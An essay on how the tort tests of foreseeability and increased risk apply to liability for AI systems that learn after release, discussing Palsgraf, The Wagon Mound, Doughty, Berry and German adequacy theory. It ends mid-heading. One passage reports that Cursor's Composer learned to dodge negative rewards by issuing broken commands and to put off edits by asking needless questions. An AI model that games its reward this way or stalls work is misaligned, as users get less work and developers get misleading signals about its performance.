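# Foreseeability and Increased Risk as Tests of Liability for AI Systems That Learn After Release

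## What the two tests ask, and what it means for a system to learn after release

Courts use foreseeability and increased risk to decide whether one person must pay for harm to another. Both tests belong to tort law, the part of private law that deals with injuries between people who may have no contract with each other. Under a foreseeability test, a defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated. Under a risk-increase test, the court asks whether the defendant's conduct made the harm that occurred more probable. Judges developed both tests long before AI systems existed, and now have to apply them to learning systems, meaning AI systems whose behaviour changes after release because of new data, feedback, stored memory or retraining.

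The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that an AI system has no legal personality. Nobody can sue the system itself, so a court has to find a person or company behind it. The usual candidates are the developer, who trains the system and issues its updates, and the deployer, who uses it in a product, service or workplace. The choice of test affects what each stands to lose in court, and therefore how much reason each has to spend on alignment. Alignment here means the training, testing, monitoring and correction that make a system less likely to behave in ways its makers and users did not intend.

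### The steps of a claim

Most such claims will be for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Abungu (2026) writes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American state courts divide negligence into five elements, and gives the example of an AI agent that runs the devices in a home. While the resident sleeps, the agent turns on the electric stove, something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned.

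To win against the developer, the resident must first establish a duty, meaning that the law required the developer to take care towards people in the resident's position. The resident must then show a breach of that duty, such as skipping a safety test. The next element is factual causation, the link between the breach and the fire, which courts usually test by asking whether the fire would have happened without the breach. If the skipped test would not have caught the fault, the developer's carelessness made no difference and the claim fails, even though the agent lit the stove. The resident must also show that the fire falls within the scope of liability, which is the part of the harm caused by the breach that the developer has to pay for. American courts call this proximate cause and English courts call it remoteness. The last element is damage, here the burns.

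Foreseeability can enter at three of the five stages, namely duty, breach and scope. Most American state courts consider it when they decide whether a duty exists, which is a question for the judge. A few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed it from that stage, following the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. Under its section 7, as Stapleton (2009) describes it, courts presume a duty wherever the defendant's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. At the breach stage, the jury weighs how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available. The particular injury matters little at this stage. In an illustration Abungu borrows from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent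 because both ran the same range of risks. The particular injury matters a great deal at the scope stage, where the jury decides whether it was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant could foresee. The judges in *Palsgraf* (1928) split over whether foreseeability belongs to duty or to scope, and *The Wagon Mound* (1961) made it the English test of remoteness.

A developer who says that nobody could have foreseen an accident may be making any of three arguments. It may argue that it owed this claimant no duty of care, or that it behaved reasonably because no sensible company guards against dangers it cannot anticipate. Or it may concede that it was careless but argue that its carelessness concerned a different danger.

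Strict liability removes the breach step, so the defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The reasoning, as *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes it, is that someone allowed to run a dangerous activity for their own purposes should also bear the loss when the danger materialises. Product liability is similar, but the claimant must prove a defect in the product instead of fault in the producer's conduct. Under either regime, a court still has to choose between foreseeability and increased risk. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economics of the subject, points out that a court applying strict liability must still decide which accidents fall within its scope.

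The point applies only narrowly in England for now. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers with government backing, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects strict product liability to cover AI mainly where a manufacturer builds it into a physical product. Negligence remains the main basis for claims over chatbots and other AI supplied as a service, unless a contract settles the matter.

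### Three uses of increased risk

To apply the but-for test, a court looks back from an accident and considers whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. It can also look forward from the conduct and consider whether it increased the risk of such an accident. Ben-Shahar traces the contrast to Guido Calabresi, who in 1975 separated a "but-for cause" from a "causal link", and to Steven Shavell, who renamed the pair retrospective and prospective causation. An act can pass either test and fail the other, so it matters how a court uses increased risk. It can do so in three ways, which have conflicting effects.

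When used as a limit, the increased-risk test narrows liability for harm that the defendant in fact caused. Suppose the resident wakes, goes downstairs to switch off the stove, and is hurt when a ceiling weakened by an old leak collapses. The resident would have stayed in bed without the agent's error, so the error passes the but-for test. But the error did not make the ceiling more likely to collapse, so a court using this limit would refuse damages.

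Used as a substitute for proof, increased risk widens liability. It helps a claimant who cannot show what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Imagine that two homes in every 10,000 suffer a stove fire each year, and that a careless software update raises the figure to three. If nobody can tell the extra fire from the other two, the probability that the update caused any given fire is the added risk divided by the total risk:

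(3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 1/3

(This assumes that the update prevented none of the fires that would have happened without it.) Under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule, a claimant with a one-in-three chance that the update caused the fire receives nothing. The claimant could recover only if the update more than doubled the risk. A court that accepts increased risk in place of proof of causation can award the full loss, say £90,000. The House of Lords did this in *Fairchild* (2002) for workers with an asbestos cancer. *FutureProof* (2026), from the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the Taskforce sees no reason why courts could not do the same for AI where the but-for test is unworkable. English courts have made such exceptions sparingly, so this is only a possibility.

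The remaining use of increased risk is to measure damages. Under proportional liability, the defendant pays the harm multiplied by the probability of having caused it, which here comes to £30,000. The claimant still cannot say whether the update caused this fire, and the court does not claim to know.

The table sets the two ideas against the questions that a court has to answer.

| Question for the court | Foreseeability | Increased risk |
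|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant owe a duty of care? | Relevant in most American states | Creating a risk of physical harm normally suffices under the Restatement |
| Did the defendant take reasonable care? | Central | Shows how much a precaution would have achieved |
| Did the defendant's conduct in fact cause the harm? | No role | Can replace but-for proof in exceptional cases |
| Is this a harm the defendant must pay for? | Excludes harm of an unforeseeable kind | Excludes harm that the conduct made no more likely |
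| How much must the defendant pay? | No role | Can fix a share equal to the probability of causation |

A court can therefore often use both foreseeability and increased risk. It could accept increased risk as proof that an update caused a fire, and then make the developer pay only if fires were foreseeable. The two tests are alternatives only in the scope row, and even there they overlap. In *Paroline* (2014), the US Supreme Court said that judges often explain proximate cause through "foreseeability or the scope of the risk created by the predicate conduct", a passage reprinted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, a page from an open legal casebook. Section 29 of the Restatement, which Reynolds and Scales (2010) set out for defence lawyers, confines liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In a negligence case those are the risks that a reasonable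 person would have foreseen, so a court must consider foreseeability to identify the relevant risks.

The two tests lead to different results when a court takes increased risk in a purely statistical sense. An update may raise the probability of an accident that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, which supports liability under the increased-risk test but weighs against it under the foreseeability test. This combination is unusual with ordinary products, but may well be more common with learning systems.

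### How a released system changes

The word "learning" covers several processes, which different people control. In one, a developer retrains a model on its users' feedback. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, does this with its coding model Composer. It releases a version of the model, observes how users respond, combines the responses into a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The company chooses what counts as a good response and when to release. Users provide the feedback but make none of these decisions, and because new versions arrive behind a setting called "Auto", users have little reason to notice that one model has replaced another. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days, is the best-known case of this kind of training going wrong.

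Online learning from users' choices has a shorter cycle. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, distinguish offline methods, which rework a store of historical data, from online ones, which try out behaviour in the live environment and adjust to the results. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is close to the online end. Cursor has to release each version and collect data on how users react before it can take the next training step. The release and data collection take one and a half to two hours. One resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Cursor can see those figures, while an individual programmer sees only fewer suggestions. The distinction between this and Composer's retraining is slight, since Cursor uses the same basic technique for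 both.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower task, can move control to a different company. Engineers from Cursor and its infrastructure partner Fireworks said in a conversation published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that they made Composer by training an open-source model further and then specialising it around real use of Cursor. The base model's publisher did not control that work and may not have known about it. A deployer who fine-tunes a model also becomes a developer, at least for the behaviour that the extra training produced.

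A system with stored memory keeps information about a user and draws on it later without changing the underlying model, so two people who type the same words can receive different answers. ChatGPT has "saved memories", which OpenAI keeps until the user deletes them, and details from past chats, which can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. The user can delete saved memories in the settings and can switch off the use of past chats, after which OpenAI schedules the information taken from them for deletion within 30 days. The user therefore decides whether memory runs and supplies its contents, while OpenAI designs the process that selects what to keep. OpenAI also changes that process. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a 2026 upgrade raised factual recall from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent on OpenAI's own measure.

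### What learning does to a claim

A behaviour that appears months after release may not have been predictable on release day. Composer is a mild example. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, it learned during training on live use to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking needless questions. Learning can also destroy good behaviour. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new patterns suddenly interferes with or erases what a model had learned before. A system might therefore lose a safeguard within a year of release, even if that safeguard had passed every test beforehand.

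A harm can be foreseeable in law even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The Law Commission describes a cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish, although its makers trained it to avoid people and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the court does not require them to have foreseen the exact mechanism. It may be enough that a robot sharing a room with an infant might hurt the infant. The makers might still avoid liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution, but that argument concerns breach rather than foreseeability.

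Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends almost entirely on how generally or narrowly the court describes it. Abungu expects claimants to describe it broadly and defendants to emphasise the peculiar chain of events. The Taskforce's conclusion also depends on the court's description. It thinks developers or deployers are highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts "of the kind in question", in the words Freshfields quote, were unforeseeable. If a court defines that kind broadly enough, every AI accident is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability, a worry the Law Commission also raises.

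The other difficulty is tracing the behaviour to somebody's choice. The Law Commission lists seven stages in building and running an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use, and a separate company may handle each. In its example of a medical diagnosis tool, the healthcare provider could stop using the tool at any moment but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have shaped the tool's behaviour considerably. When a system learns after release, its users also influence its behaviour, which keeps changing over time. At one release every five hours, a product goes through more than thirty versions in a week. A claimant applying the but-for test must find out which version acted, and then say how it would have acted if somebody in the chain had been more careful. Mills & Reeve report that the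 Taskforce hopes experts can fill such gaps by varying the prompts and watching the results. That works only if someone has kept the version that did the damage, along with whatever it had stored about the user.

Learning after release may matter less than it seems. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, argue that safety regulators certify a particular version of a product, and are very unlikely to approve one that keeps changing itself after release if the changes could affect safety. They cite a preliminary consensus among United Nations vehicle regulators against allowing such learning in cars. They also cite the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which would require a fresh assessment of a high-risk system after any substantial modification. In practice, a provider could then allow only learning whose effects it had determined in advance. They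 argue that the hard cases come mostly from systems that don't change after release, which are already unpredictable. A model can fail badly in situations that its training data barely covered, or because it fitted that data too closely. The Taskforce took a similar view in its draft statement. According to the law firm Bristows, it considered treating adaptability as a separate problem but decided that autonomy already raised the same legal issues.

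The argument is persuasive for cars and other machines that need approval before sale, but weaker for the products that learn fastest. Composer, Tab and ChatGPT's memory are general software services that change within hours or from one conversation to the next, and nobody certifies each version before it reaches the public. Learning systems also raise somewhat different legal issues from frozen ones, because their developers decide again with every update, each time with fresh evidence of how the last version behaved. The developer of a frozen system decides once to release it, and a court can examine what the developer knew on that date.

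## Palsgraf and The Wagon Mound: foreseeability as the limit

English courts now limit damages to what a careless defendant could have anticipated, but for forty years they made defendants pay for everything that followed directly from their carelessness, however surprising. The leading case concerned a chartered ship, the *Thrasyvoulos*. Stevedores, for whom the charterers were responsible, were hoisting cases of benzine when their rope or sling knocked a loose board into the hold. The board struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship, a loss of almost £200,000. Arbitrators found that a falling board might have been expected to do some damage, but that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark.

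Lord Justice Bankes, in *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), held the charterers liable for the whole ship. In his view, what the stevedores could have foreseen mattered only for deciding whether they had been careless. The charterers' junior barrister had conceded that a careless person must pay for damage greater than expected, but argued against liability for damage of an unexpected type. Bankes rejected this distinction, which later became English law. Lord Justice Scrutton agreed with Bankes and limited liability to damage that the carelessness had directly caused, so the charterers would have avoided liability only if an independent cause had produced the fire.

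### Palsgraf's two answers

New York's highest court divided four to three over a similar chain of accidents. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when two railway guards helped a man jump aboard a moving train. They dislodged his small parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper and turned out to contain fireworks. The fireworks exploded on the rails, and the shock toppled some scales onto Palsgraf, many feet away.

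In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), Cardozo wrote for the majority and dismissed Palsgraf's claim. The guards might have been careless with the man's property, but nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to a woman at the other end of the platform. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Palsgraf was outside that risk, and she could not rely on a wrong to somebody else. Cardozo treated this as a question of duty and said that proximate cause did not arise. He assumed, without deciding, that a railway careless towards Palsgraf herself would be liable for every consequence. His limit therefore determines who can sue but leaves open which injuries they can claim for.

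Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. A driver who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch. Andrews used proximate cause to limit liability, and said of how judges draw that limit, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He would consider whether the carelessness was a substantial factor in the injury, how directly the two were connected, how far apart they were in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result.

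Both judges considered foresight, but from different starting points. Cardozo considered what a guard looking at the parcel would have expected. Andrews took the explosion as given and considered what would probably follow from it, which made an injury to someone standing 25 or 30 feet away quite likely. In a short later ruling, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals refused to rehear the case and said that the result would be the same if Palsgraf had stood nearer.

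### One fire in Sydney Harbour, two findings

The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, abandoned *Polemis* in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (Simonds, 1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The ship's crew had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil spread to a wharf about 600 feet away, where Morts Dock's employees were welding. Their manager stopped the work, enquired at the oil company's wharf where the ship lay, and concluded that it was safe to continue. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating on debris in the oil. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the wharf.

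After hearing scientific evidence, the trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also fouled Morts Dock's slipways, but the company did not claim for that damage. The Australian courts followed *Polemis* and held the charterers liable for the fire because it was a direct result of the spill.

The Privy Council reversed them. Simonds held that a defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The fouled slipways made no difference, because a claimant has to establish liability for each kind of damage separately. He gave the example of a careless act that causes the same unforeseeable damage to two people, and some foreseeable damage to only one of them. Under the old rule, the person who also suffered foreseeable damage would recover for everything,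 while the other would get nothing for the same unforeseeable loss. Simonds also thought it unjust for a person to face unlimited liability for a slight lapse with one trivial foreseeable result. He did not expect the new rule to change the outcome of many cases.

Owners of ships damaged in the Wagon Mound fire brought their own claim, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* (1966), with different evidence. This time the courts accepted that a ship's engineer should have known that the oil could catch fire on water, though only in rare conditions. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would ignore such a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. Discharging the oil was illegal and wasted the charterers' money, so they had no such reason, and the shipowners won.

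The Privy Council therefore found the same fire unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966, probably because Morts Dock had a tactical reason not to prove foreseeability in the first case. Its own workers had been welding above the oil, so evidence that a fire was foreseeable would have shown that Morts Dock was careless too, and in New South Wales at the time a claimant's own carelessness could defeat the claim entirely. A finding on foreseeability thus depends on what the parties choose to prove. The second case also weakens a developer's argument that a failure was too improbable to worry about, at least if a cheap test would have caught it.

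### Kind, path and extent

Simonds left open how closely the foreseeable harm had to match what happened. The House of Lords addressed that question in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had opened a manhole nine feet deep, covered it with a tent and placed lit paraffin lamps around it. While the workers were on a tea break, two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps into the tent to explore. The younger boy knocked the lamp into the hole, where escaping paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. Flames rose thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

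Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts had rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The Lords allowed it because a child who played with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, as this boy had. Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and he thought it irrelevant that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. Jenkins pointed out that on the Scottish courts' view, a boy who tipped a lamp over himself and set fire to his clothes could recover, but a boy whose lamp exploded in his face could not.

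The working rule is that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its extent and the exact path to it need not be. The path was very odd in *United Novelty v Daniels* (1949), where a machinist in Mississippi was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a room with an open-flame gas heater. Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* recounts the theory put forward after his death, that the gasoline soaked a rat living in the machine and the rat ran towards the flame. In the version told by Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case*, the rat caught fire and ran back under the machine, which then blew up. The jury found the employer liable, and the Mississippi Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

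Law teachers use the case to show that an employer who could foresee an explosion can be liable without having foreseen the rat. Abnormal Use, a law blog, doubts that the court believed there was a rat, since any witness would probably have died in the explosion. In its view, the employer lost because it had not warned its staff against using gasoline near a flame or enforced a rule against it. That better explains why the employer was careless, but it leads to the same limit on liability, because an explosion is the danger such a warning is meant to prevent.

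Courts are even less sympathetic to defendants over the extent of an injury. Under the fragile-victim, or eggshell-skull, rule, a defendant who causes a foreseeable injury pays for all of it, even if an ordinary person would have suffered much less. In the English case of *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn set off a cancer to which he was already prone, and he died. The judge held that *The Wagon Mound* had not changed the rule, and that the employer was liable for the death because it should have foreseen the burn. Cancer is hardly the same kind of harm as a burn, so the rule seems to go further than the distinction between kind and extent would justify. If a developer should have foreseen some injury to a user, the user's unusual vulnerability does not reduce the damages the developer owes.

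### The level of description

Nine months after *Hughes*, a factory worker named Doughty lost his case over injuries from molten sodium cyanide. He had gone to the factory's heat-treatment department to deliver a message. A cauldron there held the liquid at 800 degrees Celsius, and somebody accidentally knocked its asbestos-cement cover into it. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and injured the people nearby, including Doughty. Experiments by Imperial Chemical Industries later showed that the cover's material released water above 500 degrees, and that the water turned to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years without anybody realising this.

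In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the trial judge awarded Doughty £150, and his employer appealed. Doughty's barrister compared the case to *Hughes*, arguing that a burn from escaping liquid was foreseeable because everyone knew an object falling into the cauldron might splash somebody, and that the eruption was just a more dramatic way for the liquid to escape. Lord Pearce called it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of splashing. He had also sat in *Hughes*, where he described the explosion as "but a variant of the foreseeable".

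Each result depended on how the court described the accident. If the Lords had described the Edinburgh accident as an explosion of paraffin vapour, the boy would have lost. If the Court of Appeal had described the factory accident as a burn from hot liquid, Doughty would have kept his £150. The facts of each case fit either kind of description, and the foreseeability test alone does not determine which one a judge should use.

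A better way to distinguish the cases starts from what the defendant did wrong. Leaving the lamps unguarded was careless because a child might be burned. Lord Justice Diplock, the third judge in *Doughty*, pointed out that the only known danger from dropping the cover was a splash, which would have reached about a foot from the bath. No splash touched Doughty. As far as anyone then knew, the employer could have lowered the cover into the liquid on purpose without endangering him, so Diplock thought it had broken no duty to him by letting the cover slip in.

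Brady (1965), in *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, prefers this explanation to Pearce's. If a court assumes that the employer was careless about splashing and looks only at the kind of damage, Doughty can argue that he suffered a burn, which is exactly what a splash would have caused. Brady finds no indisputably correct answer to that argument, so Pearce must have required a foreseeable kind of accident as well as a foreseeable kind of injury. Brady also advises against fixed legal categories. Fire and explosion may be the same kind of accident in an Edinburgh manhole and different kinds elsewhere, as an American appeal court held when fertiliser exploded during a fire on a ship in Texas. This advice is sensible, but following it makes results harder to predict. *Doughty* might be decided differently now, since a digest of the case, *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, records that the Privy Council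 doubted it in 2004.

### The Restatement's version

The American Law Institute tried to reduce the law's reliance on foreseeability in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. It prefers the term "scope of liability" to "proximate cause" because disputes over it are seldom about causation. A judge applying section 29 first identifies the risks that made the conduct careless, then asks whether the claimant's injury came from one of them.

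In the usual illustration, a father gives a child a loaded gun, which she drops on somebody's foot. Giving her the gun was careless because she might fire it. The father is not liable for the bruised foot, because it has nothing to do with that risk and an unloaded gun would have done the same damage. Section 29 and *The Wagon Mound* will usually give the same answer, since both depend on which risks were foreseeable. Section 29 has the advantage of tying the description of the harm to the defendant's mistake, much as Diplock did. But somebody still has to decide how broadly to describe the risk, and the Institute's commentary accepts that no rule can settle this.

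Section 7 presumes a duty, which is a larger change. A judge may make an exception only for a stated reason of principle or policy that covers a whole class of cases, not because one accident was unforeseeable. On this approach, a jury would normally decide Palsgraf's claim as a question of scope of liability, which is how Andrews had treated it. A developer could not have a claim dismissed at the duty stage by arguing that its system's behaviour was unforeseeable, but it could still win without a trial if no reasonable jury would disagree with it about breach or scope.

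American courts have followed the Institute only in part. Iowa's supreme court adopted both ideas in *Thompson v Kaczinski* (2009), after a storm blew a dismantled trampoline from a garden onto a road, where a driver swerved and crashed. It held that a jury should decide whether such a crash was among the risks of leaving the trampoline unsecured. Nebraska removed foreseeability from duty the following year. Arizona had done so in 2007, but its supreme court refused in *Quiroz v ALCOA* (2018) to adopt section 7's general presumption of a duty. Most states have kept foreseeability at the duty stage, which Abungu wants to reform for AI cases. Section 29 is a smaller change, since many courts already limited liability to the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

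### Does the test hide the real decision?

Jonathan Cardi supported the Institute's approach to duty in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005). He objected that a judge who finds no duty because an accident was unforeseeable is often deciding a question about the facts of one case, which in America is the jury's job. Such a ruling also tends to conceal the judge's reasons for thinking that this sort of defendant should not have to pay. American legal realists, including Leon Green in *The Rationale of Proximate Cause* (1927), had made this second complaint much earlier. They argued that formulas about cause and foresight disguised choices about who ought to bear a loss, and Andrews practically admitted this in his dissent the next year.

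*Doughty* gives the realists some support. The real issue was whether a factory or its worker should bear the loss from a danger that neither knew about, and it is hard to see how the difference between a splash and an eruption could settle that. But the judges partly acknowledged the issue. Lord Justice Harman said that it might well be desirable for employers to insure their workers against such accidents, but that this was not the law of negligence. Diplock said that a ruling for Doughty would amount to strict liability. The criticism does establish that "kind of harm" is flexible enough for a judge to reach either result and describe it as applying the same rule.

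Defenders of the test say it ties liability to fault. Simonds thought that holding people responsible only for the probable consequences of their acts matched ordinary moral ideas. The test also gives people notice of what they may have to pay for, since they can guard only against dangers they can discover. Doughty's employer had bought the covers from a reputable manufacturer for this purpose, and it is hard to say what else the employer should have done.

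The argument from notice is strong when the defendant has behaved reasonably, but then the claim fails for lack of breach anyway. It is weaker at the scope stage, where the defendant has already been careless. The crew of the *Wagon Mound* did not need to know that furnace oil burns on water to know that they should not spill it, and ordinary care would have prevented the fire as well as the mess. That leaves Simonds's point about proportion, that a small lapse should not make a defendant liable for enormous and unrelated losses. This seems fair, but it does little to show whether the limit encourages people to take care, which is how economists try to defend *Palsgraf*.

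The protection is also temporary. Once Imperial Chemical Industries had published or shared what it learned about the covers, the next factory to drop one into a cauldron would have struggled to argue that the eruption was unforeseeable. A developer that releases a new version every week can create new dangers much faster than a maker of cauldron covers, but it also receives evidence about them much sooner.

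### One learning-system accident, described three ways

Suppose a care home uses a learning system to remind residents to take their medicine. Every week the developer retrains it on ratings from the staff, who give repeated reminders low scores. After one update the system begins to combine reminders that fall close together, and it sends a resident a reminder to take two doses of a blood thinner at once. She suffers a serious bleed. The developer had an automatic check that compares reminders with prescriptions, but carelessly failed to run it on this update. The check would have caught the error and stopped the release. Breach and factual causation are therefore clear, and only the scope of liability is in dispute.

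| How the court describes the harm | Was it foreseeable? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ratings taught the system to merge two doses of a blood thinner into one reminder | Probably not, unless an earlier version had done something similar | The developer pays nothing |
| A retrained system gave a patient the wrong dose | Yes | The developer pays for the bleed |
| A fault in medical software injured a patient | Yes, as it would be for almost any such accident | The developer pays for the bleed |

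The developer would cite *Doughty* and argue for the narrow description, saying nobody knew that ratings could have this effect. The resident would cite *Hughes* and answer that a wrong dose was a known danger, however the system arrived at it. If she had a rare clotting disorder that made the bleed far worse, the fragile-victim rule would entitle her to damages for the full injury.

The two broader descriptions give the same answer here, but they would not always. Suppose the same update also made the reminder screen flash, which caused another resident to have an epileptic seizure. The skipped check was never designed to detect flashing, but running it would have prevented the seizure too, because it would have blocked the whole update over the wrong doses. A court would hold the developer liable for the seizure if it described the risk as "injury from faulty medical software", but not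 if it described the risk as "a wrong dose".

The second answer looks right under section 29, because the check existed to prevent wrong doses and skipping it was careless for that reason. The epileptic resident could respond by alleging a different mistake, such as failing to test whether updates made the screen unsafe to look at. If a reasonable developer would have run that test, the seizure falls within the risk. The dispute then shifts from how to describe the harm to what the developer should have tested, and a court can hear evidence on that. For the resident who bled, the best evidence may be the developer's own check, since a company that built a test for wrong doses can hardly say that it never foresaw one.

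## The falling tree and the German lorry: increased risk as a limit and as evidence

A court can also limit liability by comparing probabilities, without deciding what anyone should have foreseen. The usual illustration is a streetcar accident in the Pennsylvania borough of Sugar Notch. Bryan Berry was driving the car through a violent windstorm, well above the local limit of eight miles an hour, when a large chestnut tree blew down on it, crushing the roof and injuring him. Berry sued, and the jury found that the borough had been careless to leave the tree standing. The borough blamed Berry's speed, because a slower car would not have been under the tree when it fell.

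In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), Justice Fell called this argument ingenious but "somewhat sophistical". Berry kept his damages. Fell reasoned that Berry's speed had put him there by "the merest chance", since the tree might as easily have hit a slow car, and a high speed might have carried Berry past it. He thought the answer might have been different if the tree had fallen ahead of the car, because speed could then have prevented Berry from stopping in time.

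Later writers often use the case to show when a careless defendant escapes liability. Berry was the claimant, and the court was deciding whether his own speeding should defeat his claim, but the reasoning applies equally to a defendant. The borough also argued, more plausibly, that the speed had made Berry's injuries worse. Fell accepted that it might have, but he saw no way for a jury to separate the added harm from the injuries Berry would have suffered at a lower speed.

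### A cause that leaves the odds unchanged

Berry's speeding was a but-for cause of the accident, because the tree would have missed a slower car. But it had no "causal link" to the accident in Guido Calabresi's 1975 sense of the phrase, because speeding does not make falling trees more likely to hit streetcars. In Shavell's later terms, it was a retrospective cause, not a prospective one. As a federal judge, Calabresi (1998) described a way to check for a causal link in *Zuchowicz v. United States*. A court can consider whether repeating the wrong would make a similar accident more likely. He applied this to speeding drivers who hit children darting out from behind trees. If even a driver at the legal speed could not have stopped in time, the speeder is not liable, although a slower car would have been somewhere else when the child ran out.

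It may seem odd that an act can cause an accident without making such accidents more likely. Let *a* be the proportion of journeys on which a falling tree hits the streetcar only if it speeds, and *b* the proportion on which a tree hits it only if it keeps to the limit. Speeding then changes the probability of a hit by

*a* − *b*

Berry's journey belongs to *a*. But on about as many other journeys, speeding would save the car from a tree that would have hit it at a lower speed, so *a* and *b* roughly cancel out. (If anything, *b* is larger, since a fast car spends less time under each tree.) As Ben-Shahar explains, conduct can raise the probability of harm only if it causes the harm in some circumstances. The converse is false, because Berry's speeding caused the harm without raising its probability.

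This comparison requires a careful alternative, which for Berry was driving at eight miles an hour. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, points out that strict liability supplies no such alternative, because the defendant's care is irrelevant. American courts therefore limit strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a machine is dangerous because it throws out rocks, a business that suffers from its noise has to prove negligence. A court might compare an update to a learning system with a more careful update, the previous version or no system at all. The choice would matter, because an update that is riskier than the previous version may still be much safer than having no system.

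### Adequate causes in German law

German civil courts apply a similar limit called the adequacy theory. Johannes von Kries, a physiologist who also wrote about probability, developed it in the 1880s. Conduct is an adequate cause of harm if it appreciably raised the objective possibility of that kind of harm. The court assesses this from the time of the conduct, using what an exceptionally well-informed observer could have known and anything else the defendant knew.

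Whether an act seems to increase a risk depends heavily on what the observer knows. Someone who knew exactly when the chestnut tree would fall would have said that speeding raised Berry's risk from nothing to near certainty. German courts assume an observer who knows less than that but more than the reasonable person in *The Wagon Mound*, so the adequacy theory tends to exclude fewer harms. The difference could be large for a learning system, since an expert with full access to its training data and records might have expected behaviour that would surprise an ordinary competent developer.

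German criminal courts also refuse to attribute very unusual results to a defendant. Hefendehl's lecture notes *Der objektive Unrechtstatbestand* (2024) give the example of a gunshot victim who dies when the ambulance crashes on the way to hospital. Shooting someone slightly raises their chance of dying in an ambulance crash, but the crash is not the danger that the gunman created. Raising a risk is also not enough if the law permits that risk. A woman who persuades a rich aunt to take a flight, hoping that the plane will crash, is not responsible for the aunt's death if it does. On this reasoning, a developer would not be responsible for an accident merely because releasing the system made it possible.

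Germany's Federal Court of Justice has decided a case similar to Berry. A driver approached a crossing at 140 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 100, as another car pulled out. He braked from 35 metres away and hit it. Even at 100 he could not have stopped in that distance, but he would have arrived 0.3 seconds later, when the other car would have cleared his lane. The court held him responsible. It considered what would have happened from the moment the danger arose, and from then on his speeding left the other car too little time to get clear.

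Hefendehl objects that speed limits exist to help drivers recognise danger in time, and that a law-abiding driver who had set off slightly earlier would have reached the crossing at the same moment. Speeding made a crash much more likely once the other car had pulled out, but over the whole journey it did not make the two cars more likely to arrive together. The increased-risk test therefore depends on the point from which a court measures the risk, much as foreseeability depends on how the court describes the harm. Neither test replaces the other in German criminal law. Hefendehl (2023), in *Fahrlässigkeitsdelikte*, lists foreseeability of the result and its attribution to the defendant as separate requirements for crimes of negligence.

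### The lorry and the drunken cyclist

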